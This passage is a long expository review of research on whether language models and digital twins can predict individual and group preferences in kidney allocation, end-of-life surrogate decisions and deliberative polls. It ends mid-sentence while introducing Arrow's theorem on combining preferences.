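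People and models can agree on each feature separately but disagree about which feature matters more. To check, the researchers used 28 comparisons that 289 people had answered for *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or in remission from skin cancer, which makes eight kinds of patient. People and models both ranked the two kinds of young light drinkers highest and the two kinds of old heavy drinkers lowest. The table shows how often four of the models chose each kind in between, averaged over all the comparisons involving that kind.

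| Patient | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young heavy drinker, healthy | 57% | 43% | 61% | 68% |
| Young heavy drinker, past cancer | 29% | 34% | 46% | 54% |
| Old light drinker, healthy | 72% | 68% | 58% | 47% |
| Old light drinker, past cancer | 43% | 51% | 41% | 31% |

When two patients were equally healthy, people put age ahead of drinking and favoured the young heavy drinker over the old light drinker. Gemini 1.5 Pro and both DeepSeek models did the same. The other five models favoured the old light drinker, although Gemma 3 did so by only one or two percentage points. The paper's text describes Gemini 1.5 Pro as the only exception among the models, but the win rates clearly show that both DeepSeek models also favoured the young heavy drinker.

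Some models also treated their first priority as absolute. For example, DeepSeek-V3 ranked every young patient above every old one. People were more flexible and might choose an old patient over a young one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

These orderings depend on how the questions are presented. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation, but put age first when given each question on its own. When Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given each question on its own, they chose between a young heavy drinker and an equally healthy old light drinker by picking whichever one was called "Patient A". Answers like these are not a sound basis for inferring a trade-off rate.

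The models were much more uniform than people. On the 14 questions, 17.31% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.24% to 6.31% of model answers, depending on the model. The comparison is a little unfair, because 60 runs of one model are more like one person answering 60 times than like 60 people, but it does show that repeated runs cannot stand in for a population. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when they had the option, and rewording that option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

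### What training on human choices repaired

The same researchers fine-tuned four small open models (trained the existing models further) on choices by 132 people, using 30 answers from each person for training and ten for testing. The table shows the share of test answers predicted correctly by each model and by two conventional methods that learned only from these data.

| Model | Two patients, before | Two patients, after | With a coin option, before | With a coin option, after |
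|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6% | – | 66.6% |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the language models, but the best one only reached about the level of a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the patients. After fine-tuning, the models favoured lighter drinkers about as often as people did. They also began to toss coins, which none had done before.

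However, the fine-tuned models mostly tossed coins on the wrong questions. More than 60% of their tosses came on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. If people tossed a coin on 30% of questions, as in McElfresh and colleagues' first study, a model that tossed at random equally often would be wrong on 70% of its tosses and miss 70% of theirs. The fine-tuned models had learned that people are often undecided, but they were probably not much better than this random model at predicting which questions people would be undecided on.

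The training examples also did not identify who had made each choice, so when people disagree about a pair, the model can do no better than give the more common answer. Fine-tuning on such examples can therefore teach a model the priorities of a group, but not those of Ruth in particular.

### Choosing a fair division and producing one

A model's decisions can also differ from people's because it cannot carry out its own preference. Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna had language models divide goods among several people, telling the models how much each person valued each item. Two standards of fairness can conflict in this task. A division is equitable if everyone places the same value on their own share, and envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. If Ann values her share at 5 and Ben values his at 8, the division is not equitable, but Ann does not envy Ben if she values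 his share at only 4.

People often prefer equitable divisions. The models rarely produced them, but picked them disproportionately often from a list of ready-made divisions. In *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, Khanna (2026) attributes the models' failure to produce equitable divisions partly to the difficulty of computing them. The models struggled even when explicitly instructed to produce one. Someone who looked only at the divisions the models produced would conclude that they gave little weight to equal outcomes, but their choices from the list suggest the opposite.

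In another experiment, models judged whether a share they had received was fair. Their threshold for calling a share fair was higher than people's, and they gave more weight to envy. Fine-tuning brought their answers closer to the majority's, but Khanna reports that it did not capture subtler differences in what people consider fair.

### Newer models prefer a lottery

More recent models differ from people in another way. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families. Seven were tested both with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem before answering), for a total of 19 versions. In the scenario, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. The models could give the kidney to either patient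 or leave the decision to chance.

About 68% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the habit and 3% gave it to the other patient. The rest chose to decide at random, as most of the models did almost every time. Models with extended reasoning chose the patient without the habit in 9.4% of their answers, and models without extended reasoning did so in 24.7%. The exceptions did not match people either. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4 mini gave the kidney to the other patient about 20% of the time.

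The models and people rated patients almost equally responsible for the behaviour, averaging 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models rated it much more unfair to let the behaviour decide who gets the kidney (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people). Their written reasoning usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility, then set it aside in favour of equal treatment.

The older models almost never chose to toss a coin, while these almost always did. Hosseini and colleagues tried several wordings of the random option, including "flip a coin", and found that the wording did not explain the difference. They point instead to the scenario, in which the patients differed only in a habit that made no difference to the medical outcome. The lack of a medical difference is probably the more important feature, because some of the older questions also had patients who differed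 only in drinking, but left open the possibility that the heavier drinker would benefit less from a transplant.

The models' answers also depended more than people's on what the patient with the habit had known about the risk. Among models without extended reasoning, the share choosing the patient without the habit fell from 37.4% when the other patient had known the risk to 12.6% when that patient had no access to the information, while people's answers hardly changed. Hosseini and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether behaviour should count, so the models' answers are not obviously worse than people's, but a model that answers this way will mispredict most people's immediate choices.

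*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) similarly found that when principles of medical ethics conflicted, all 11 models chose justice most often, and mostly treated justice as equal shares. The models differed more over whether to help a patient or avoid doing harm.

### When doctors disagree

Models do not put equal treatment first in every medical decision. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which two recommendations were both medically reasonable but served different values. One case was about whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Twenty-five American doctors decided each case once, and 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided it ten times each.

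The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither recommendation won more than 70% of their votes. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. The models were about as consistent on the cases that divided the doctors as on the others, with an average correlation of almost zero (−0.005). So even if a model usually gives the majority's recommendation, its consistency is not evidence that the majority is large.

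The researchers also fitted a weighted sum to each set of decisions to estimate the weight given to a patient's wishes, a patient's benefit, avoiding harm and justice. Most models' weights fell within the range of individual doctors' weights, and the models differed from one another. The weights depend on judgments about which values each recommendation serves, and doctors who made those judgments independently agreed on only 59% of them. Still, Chandak and colleagues reasonably conclude that relying on a single model would apply one set of priorities to a great many patients, whereas twenty-five doctors would apply a range of priorities.

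### Matching a group and missing its members

Even a model that reproduced the doctors' disagreement exactly might not predict any particular doctor's choices. Suppose 100 people choose between patients A and B, and 60 choose B. The table compares four ways of predicting their choices.

| Prediction | Predicted share choosing B | Individual choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The right 60 people choose B | 60% | 100% |
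| A random 60 people choose B | 60% | 52% on average |
| The worst possible 60 people choose B | 60% | 20% |
| Everyone chooses B | 100% | 60% |

The first three predictions get the group result exactly right. Their accuracy on individuals ranges from 20% to 100%, because wrong predictions of B cancel out wrong predictions of A in the group total. The last prediction is badly wrong about the group but more accurate than the random one on individuals. A good match to a poll is therefore weak evidence that a model could choose on Ruth's behalf.

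### Building a digital twin

To predict individuals, researchers build digital twins. They usually leave the model itself unchanged and put what they know about a person into its instructions:

1. The person answers a long questionnaire or sits for an interview.
2. The researchers give the language model the answers or the transcript, and tell it to respond as that person would.
3. The model and the person answer the same new questions separately.
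4. The researchers compare the two sets of answers.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build a digital twin of each person, which they called a generative agent. They reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is the agents' accuracy divided by the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again, so the agents got fewer than 85% of the answers right.

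The division adjusts for people's inconsistency, but relative accuracy can exceed 100% because a machine can predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. For someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a twin that always gave that answer would have a relative accuracy of 118% (80% divided by 68%).

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) raises two other concerns about the 2024 study. Its data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how closely the interviews resembled the test questions. It also measured correlation across questions for each person, which can be high even for a twin built with no information about that person. If almost everyone strongly supports clean water and opposes doubling taxes, a twin that gives these answers for everybody will correlate well with each person but will not help tell them apart.

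### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 19 studies and 164 preregistered outcomes on subjects such as politics, privacy, shopping and work. The 1,784 participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background, which took nearly two and a half hours on average. The researchers created each participant's twin by giving GPT-4.1 all of that person's answers.

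The researchers measured accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins of people who give high answers tend to give high answers too.

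| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds because random answers score 0.629. Adding hundreds of extra answers to a twin given only facts such as age, income and party improved its accuracy by almost nothing. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

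Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar backgrounds, who rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4 out of 7. Their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the full twins show which person feels less in control. Full twins like these would help identify the patients who care most about waiting time, but wouldn't show how much any of them would give up to shorten the wait.

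The twins were also unreliable at predicting group averages. Their mean answer to a question differed from the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people.

Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Neither did a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, did worse. These results suggest that a more capable model does not automatically make a better twin, though they do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

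The study later appeared in *Science Advances*, according to *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, *Science News*, September 2026) probably covers the same study. It reports that digital twins do not yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and found five:

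- The twins were not individual enough. They were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information than to the answers of their own humans, and they varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still to those of twins that knew only demographic facts.
- They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views and religious habits.
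- They had opinions of their own. The twins trusted other people more than their humans did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- They were too rational and knew too much. On factual questions, they tended to answer perfectly where people made mistakes.

People often show an attraction effect, in which adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes that original option more popular. The twins did not show this effect in a new experiment. Many of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants corrected choices that depended on an irrelevant option, so a twin that doesn't show the effect might make choices closer to those its person would endorse. Peng and colleagues did not test this, and the twins were not reliably rational. They strongly preferred default options in a well-known experiment but showed no such preference in a new one, perhaps because the model's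 training data included descriptions of the well-known one.

In a test by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). They also tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). We would expect exaggerated differences between groups if twins rely on stereotypes.

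Researchers can catch some failures in simulated opinions without surveying many people. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) checked whether simulated opinions about online misinformation were logically consistent and matched what the people concerned would expect. They tested nine models with several methods, including fine-tuning, and no combination passed every check.

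### Predicting kidney choices from earlier ones

Answers to general questionnaires may be the wrong information for predicting how a person will make a trade-off. The person's earlier choices of the same kind should help more, and *Who Gets the Kidney?* tests this. The researchers gave seven language models 20 of a person's decisions about who should get a kidney and asked them to predict 20 more. The models got between 51% and 64% right, and most did about as well or better without the examples. GPT-4o's accuracy was 60.5% without them and 57.2% with them. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions got 82.4% right, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use.

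In a 2026 test with a more encouraging result, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues (*Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*) had GPT-4 predict choices between two kidney offers for the same patient. The offers differed in how long the patient would wait, how long the kidney would work normally and how long it would then work poorly. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% of choices correctly after seeing one earlier choice, 78.2% after three and 80.0% after five.

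The 605 patients in this test were synthetic. Cheng and colleagues generated them from a statistical model of real patients' answers, which gives each simulated patient their own weights and adds random error. GPT-4 was therefore predicting choices generated by a formula, and real people's choices may be less regular. The researchers also don't report how accurate GPT-4 is without seeing a patient's earlier choices, or how accurate it would be to always predict the average patient's choice. Earlier work found that GPT-4 and similar models could predict average choices about 70% of the time. If that holds here, much of GPT-4's 80% accuracy comes from knowing what patients generally want, and only a fairly small part depends on the individual.

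Those simulated patients were also choosing for themselves between features that everyone values in the same direction, such as how long a kidney lasts. People disagree about whether dependants should count at all, so knowing the average preference helps less there. In the heart-transplant study, where the choices were about other people, language models that were given a person's earlier answers and explanations did not predict that person's choices better than a weighted sum did.

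### New situations

A digital twin might describe a person's current views well but fail to predict them when circumstances change. HugAgent, a test by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, measures the two abilities separately. The researchers interviewed 54 people about universal healthcare, public surveillance and building denser housing. They then had language models infer each person's current views and predict that person's answers in new hypothetical situations.

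The best model inferred 77.56% of people's current views correctly, according to *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a report on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score in new situations, 68.61%. When people answered again after two weeks, they matched their own earlier answers 85.66% of the time, so people's inconsistency alone does not explain the models' errors.

Giving GPT-4o an interview with the person raised its accuracy in new situations from 39.83% to 63.11%. Longer interviews did not reliably improve accuracy further, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 61.79% to 58.96% as the number of interview rounds grew. 虎嗅网 suggests that a long conversation may give a model a more detailed profile of the person without showing how that person weighs competing considerations.

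The results on the healthcare questions support this interpretation. GPT-4o was right only 49.36% of the time about whether a new situation would change someone's view, but when it correctly recognised a change, it got the direction right 88.89% of the time. Predicting a trade-off requires knowing both whether a view will change and in which direction. It is easy to guess that Ruth will be less inclined to give the kidney to patient B if B would gain fewer years, but a model has to know her trade-off rate to predict when she will switch to A.

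## Estimating informed preferences without informing people

GPT-4o often failed to tell whether a new situation would change someone's view, and new information raises the same difficulty. To predict Ruth's informed preference, a machine has to work out what she would choose after a briefing she has not had. Researchers have approached this with survey statistics, people's quick first answers and simulated discussions. These predictions are needed most for patients who have lost the ability to decide, because nobody can brief them.

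### Comparing people who know more with people who know less

Political scientists, including Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus, have used surveys to estimate what a better informed public would want. *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach* describes the usual survey. It tests people's political knowledge, for example by asking how many senators each state has, and records their policy views and their background, such as income and party. The researchers then fit an equation of this kind:

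support = *a* + *b* × knowledge + *c* × background + *d* × (knowledge × background)

The last term lets the effect of knowledge vary between groups. To estimate informed opinion, the researchers set everyone's knowledge to the maximum and calculate the support the equation predicts.

Suppose knowledge is scored from 0 to 1. One group has an average score of 0.4, and 60% of its members support a policy. If support in this group falls by 20 points per unit of knowledge, its estimated informed support (at a score of 1) is 60 − 20 × 0.6 = 48%. A second group of the same size has an average score of 0.7 and 40% support. If its support rises by 10 points per unit, its estimated informed support is 40 + 10 × 0.3 = 43%. Overall support falls from 50% to 45.5%, because the second group's 3-point rise offsets only part of the first group's 12-point fall.

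The method assumes that if people who know little learned more, they would think like well-informed people of the same background. Suppose 40% of the first group know everything on the test and the other 60% know nothing. The figures then imply that 48% of the knowledgeable members support the policy and 68% of the others do. The method attributes this whole gap to knowledge. But people who follow politics may also trust the government less, and if that explains all of the gap, teaching the others would leave support at 60%. Researchers can add trust to the equation, but they cannot measure everything that leads some people to learn more than others.

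Experiments avoid this problem by giving information to randomly chosen people. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2005) used surveys and randomised experiments and found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, significantly influence Americans' political judgments. Tests of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this effect. Someone could likewise get full marks on a quiz about transplants without knowing that patient B's dependants have other people to look after them.

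The best evidence for the statistical method comes from Sturgis (2003). *Knowledge and collective preferences* compares the method's estimates with deliberative polling results for the same respondents and finds the two broadly similar. Political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences, but these effects tended to cancel out, so collective opinion shifted substantially on only a minority of issues.

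This supports using the method for a whole population. It is much less useful for predicting one person's choice, because it gives the same estimate to everyone with the same recorded background. If 48% of a group would support a policy once informed, the best guess is that each member would oppose it, and that guess would be right only 52% of the time.

### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

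A person's first reaction is quick to collect and may help predict what they will conclude later. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried to use such reactions to reduce the number of slow judgements needed to train a machine. The project was a collaboration between the University of Oxford and Ought, a research organisation.

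They designed two tasks in which people gave the probability that a statement was true:

- In the Fermi task, people judged numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They answered within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds and another 180 seconds to revise.
- In the Politifact task, people judged claims by American politicians and journalists and could search the web. The three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

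More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgements. The researchers trained several algorithms to predict a person's final answer to a question. Some used collaborative filtering, which predicts a customer's film ratings from those of similar customers. Another, a Bayesian regression, pooled everybody's answers to the same question and ignored who gave them. The table shows the average squared error, so lower is better. For the "few slow answers" columns, the researchers removed 97% of the slow answers from the training data.

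| Prediction method | Fermi, all slow answers | Fermi, few slow answers | Politifact, all slow answers | Politifact, few slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Best collaborative filter | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
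| Always the truth, with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Removing nearly all of the slow answers did little harm on Politifact, where no method was very accurate to begin with. On Fermi, the regression lost about 40% of its advantage over always guessing 50%. Quick answers can therefore replace some slow ones, but this was easy in this dataset because people's slow answers differed less from their quick ones than the researchers had hoped.

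The project also collected too little data. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, so their differences in skill were hard to distinguish from noise. This helps explain why a regression that ignored each person's identity did as well as any other method. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the algorithms of the time to learn which ones people would find difficult. Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* page lists the data-collection app as discontinued.

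Language models have since removed one of these obstacles. Evans and colleagues could not get the models of 2018 to learn from so few questions, and thought that a model able to work out the true answers would make better predictions. Current models can make rough numerical estimates and research political claims. But the "average answer, given the truth" row shows that a machine given every correct answer, and how people typically respond to true and false statements, would still have about 80% of the error of always guessing 50%. To do better, it would also have to predict what a particular person would find out and what they would get wrong. This could be harder for a capable model, since digital twins already tend to show more knowledge than the people they simulate.

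Preferences add a further difficulty, because no fact determines how much a dependant should count. The researchers tried a third task, asking scientists how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

### Simulating the discussion

A researcher can have language models play the participants in a discussion and record their final opinions, instead of predicting the result directly. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for checking such simulations against 708 real groups of four Americans. Each group received one statement, such as that the position of the planets at your birth can influence your personality. Participants privately rated their agreement with the statement, chatted with each of the other three in turn, and then privately rated their agreement again. They received no briefing, so the benchmark tests the effect of discussion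 more than the effect of information.

The researchers gave each simulated participant a real person's demographic details, initial opinion, reasons and first public post. They then compared the views in its messages with those in the person's messages, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. GPT-5 mini came closest on the main set of topics, with an average error of 1.04 points when it continued the real conversation and 1.28 when language models produced the whole conversation. Every model did worse in the second case because its errors became part of the conversation it was responding to.

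The simulated participants' opinions also converged much more than those of real groups, which were about as spread out after the discussion as before. Training Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on real messages brought this convergence nearer to the human level. On topics the model had not seen in training, its average error in full conversations fell from 1.68 to 1.36, which remains more than one step on the six-point scale. Chuang and colleagues report that people and models still changed their opinions differently.

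They leave the analysis of individuals to future work. Neither a realistic average nor a realistic spread of opinion guarantees that the individuals are right.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models against a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The researchers created 498 simulated participants using the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. They had the simulated participants read short summaries of the arguments, then hold three rounds of discussion in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side, for the real panel and two of the models.

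| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |

All six models ended with a majority against resuming. An estimate that the panel would stay at 57.0% would have missed the final result by 2.2 points, while the closest model missed it by about 10. The models missed it even though all six could name the panel's recommendation when asked directly.

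The discussion itself seems to have had little effect on the agents' final positions. When each agent wrote alone, without seeing anyone else's contributions, the final shares were within nine points of those after a discussion. In another test, the researchers gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. Between 81% and 93% switched sides when the argument was presented as their own earlier statement. In every model, fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when no source was given. Human participants in Goyal and colleagues' data tended to move towards the position their group had supported.

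The test was hard for the models. They had five facts about each person and a few short texts, and the researchers had turned off their extended reasoning, whereas the real panel had three days with experts and moderators. When the agents also received the respondent's real first answer, the final shares moved closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took the same side as that answer. The agents' final answers cannot be compared with those of particular people, because the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys. Many people may have changed sides in opposite directions even though the panel's total stayed steady.

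### Patients who can no longer decide

When a patient cannot make decisions and has left no instructions, most American states direct doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen, which is also the machine's task.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports on 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and a total of 2,595 surrogates independently predicted their answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and discussing treatment beforehand did not improve accuracy. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists two studies in which surrogates who had heard about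 the patient's preferences or values were more accurate.

High accuracy can mean little when most patients make the same choice. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates matched 76.5% of patients' choices about stroke treatment, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, did not exceed 0.18 in any scenario. For one drug, surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so always answering "yes" would have been slightly more accurate.

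Shalowitz and colleagues tested a similarly simple rule across many scenarios. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates were right in 78.4%. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to find out how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex.

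*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction (2025)* describes the first working version, trained on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey about ageing. It predicted whether people would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Versions based on demographic facts, medical information and richer personal data were all more accurate than the participants' partners, reaching up to 70.6%.

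Language models have reached similar accuracy on an artificial test. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues used 50 synthetic cancer patients who chose between treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. They gave GPT-4 28 of each patient's choices and had it predict 20 more. GPT-4 was right 70.5% of the time. With only five example choices per patient, it was right 53% of the time, little better than chance. The researchers compare GPT-4's accuracy to that of surrogates, but the surrogates were predicting real people's answers to different questions.

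All these predictors are designed to predict people's survey answers, which may not be informed. For example, many people have mistaken ideas about resuscitation, and fewer than one in five patients whose hearts stop in hospital live to be discharged. If someone says "yes" to resuscitation because they expect it to work most of the time, a predictor that matches their answer reproduces their mistake.

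### Whose evidence counts

Critics of Rid and Wendler's proposal object that an accurate prediction can still fail to respect a patient's autonomy. If a hospital withholds treatment because most people of the patient's age and sex would refuse it, the patient's own values and reasons have played no part.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, respond by defending a personalised preference predictor. It would be a language model trained further on one patient's interviews, emails, medical records or other writing, ideally with consent given in advance. They argue that it need not understand a patient's reasons to be useful. If a grandfather would refuse treatment when his chance of recovery is below 25%, knowing this helps his family respect his wishes even if nobody knows why he chose that figure. They intend the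 tool to support surrogates, and point out that some patients have none.

Marchegiani (2026) replies in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's writing contains relevant evidence, doctors and relatives should read it directly, with its date and context, because training a model on it loses both. If the writing contains no such evidence, she argues, the model will rely on patterns in the general population instead, while sounding like the patient. She proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and quote them word for word.

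Her warning about false confidence is persuasive, and quotations are better when a patient has addressed the question. But the dilemma is less convincing for trade-offs, where the evidence may be spread over many small choices. Ruth doesn't say in any single answer that a dependant is worth 3 life years, but a machine can estimate this from all her answers together. Relatives who read 40 such answers would still need a way to combine them.

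Earp and colleagues also say that the tool should sometimes recommend something other than what the patient would actually choose. For example, if a patient with a morbid fear of needles would refuse an injection that their deeper values favour, the tool should recommend the injection. This moves the target from the patient's likely choice towards an idealised preference, which makes the tool harder to test. The usual test compares predictions with the choices that competent people make in hypothetical cases, so the recommendation would count as an error.

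In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not the patient's likely choice. The surrogates commonly thought that surrogates should decide how to use a prediction, even if that meant departing from the patient's preferences.

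### What a direct test would involve

A direct test would compare a machine's predictions with the choices that the same people make after a briefing:

1. Each participant makes a series of choices.
2. The machine receives those choices and the briefing materials, and the researchers record its prediction of each informed choice.
3. The participants go through the briefing and choose again.
4. The researchers compare each person's new choices with the predictions.

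A comparison group that answers twice without the briefing would show how many changes are ordinary inconsistency. The machine also has to do better than predicting that nobody will change their mind. If 20 of 100 people change which patient they choose after the briefing, that prediction is correct for the other 80.

| Prediction | Informed choices predicted correctly | Switchers identified |
|---|---|---|
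| Nobody switches | 80% | 0 of 20 |
| A random 20 people switch | 68% on average | 4 of 20 on average |
| 15 people switch, and 10 of them do | 85% | 10 of 20 |

The second machine predicts the right number of changes but is less accurate than the first, which predicts none. The third is only five points more accurate than the first, but it is the only one that has learned much about how information affects individuals. A study should therefore report accuracy separately for people who switch and people who do not.

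None of the studies above ran this test on preferences. Evans and colleagues came closest by predicting individuals' later answers, but their questions were factual and they did not compare their algorithms' predictions with each person's own quick answer. Keswani and colleagues' kidney study asked the same people the same questions over about two weeks, and a similar study could add a briefing halfway through.

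## Combining many people's preferences into one rule

Well-informed people can disagree about which patient should get a hospital's only available kidney, so the hospital would need a way to combine their preferences even if a machine correctly predicted everyone's informed choices. Somebody has to choose a method of aggregation, which combines several people's preferences into one ranking or rule, and the method can determine who gets the kidney.

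Suppose Ruth sits on a committee with Omar and Lena, and all three have had the same briefing. Ruth counts each dependant as 1 life year, Omar as 1.5 and Lena as 6. As before, patient A scores 12, and patient B scores higher only if each dependant counts as more than 2 life years.

| Method | Life years per dependant | B's score | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, which follows the middle rate | 1.5 | 11 | A |
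| Mean of the three rates | 2.83 | 13.67 | B |
| Mean of dependants per life year, turned back into a rate | 1.64 | 11.27 | A |
| Mean of weights scaled to sum to one | 1.88 | 11.75 | A |

The last row averages the three people's weights on a life year and a dependant, which are 0.5 and 0.5 for Ruth, 0.4 and 0.6 for Omar, and 0.14 and 0.86 for Lena. The averages are 0.35 and 0.65, which makes a dependant worth 1.88 life years. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged their participants' heart-transplant weights the same way.

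Asking how many life years a dependant is worth gives the same information as asking how many dependants a life year is worth. But averaging the answers to one question gives B the kidney, and averaging the answers to the other gives it to A.

The methods also differ in how they treat exaggeration. If Lena claimed a rate of 60, the scaled weights would produce a rate of 2.27 and B would get the kidney, while the majority vote would still choose A. However, under majority voting Lena loses every time she disagrees with both colleagues, no matter how many kidneys they allocate. Someone who thinks she should win her share of disputes holds a value about the whole rule, and Flanigan and Si showed that questions about single cases can miss such values.

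### What Arrow and Harsanyi proved

Majority voting is at least consistent when only life years and dependants matter. The higher a person's rate, the more they favour the patient with more dependants, so the majority always sides with Omar, whose rate is in the middle. Majority voting can become inconsistent when a third feature matters. Suppose one member of another committee looks only at life years, another only at dependants and a third only at waiting time.

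| Patient | Life years gained | Dependants | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| G | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| H | 9 | 1 | 6 |

When a committee votes on three options in pairs, F beats G by two votes to one, G beats H by two to one, and H beats F by two to one. The votes therefore give the committee no consistent ranking, even though every member has one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states the theorem, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

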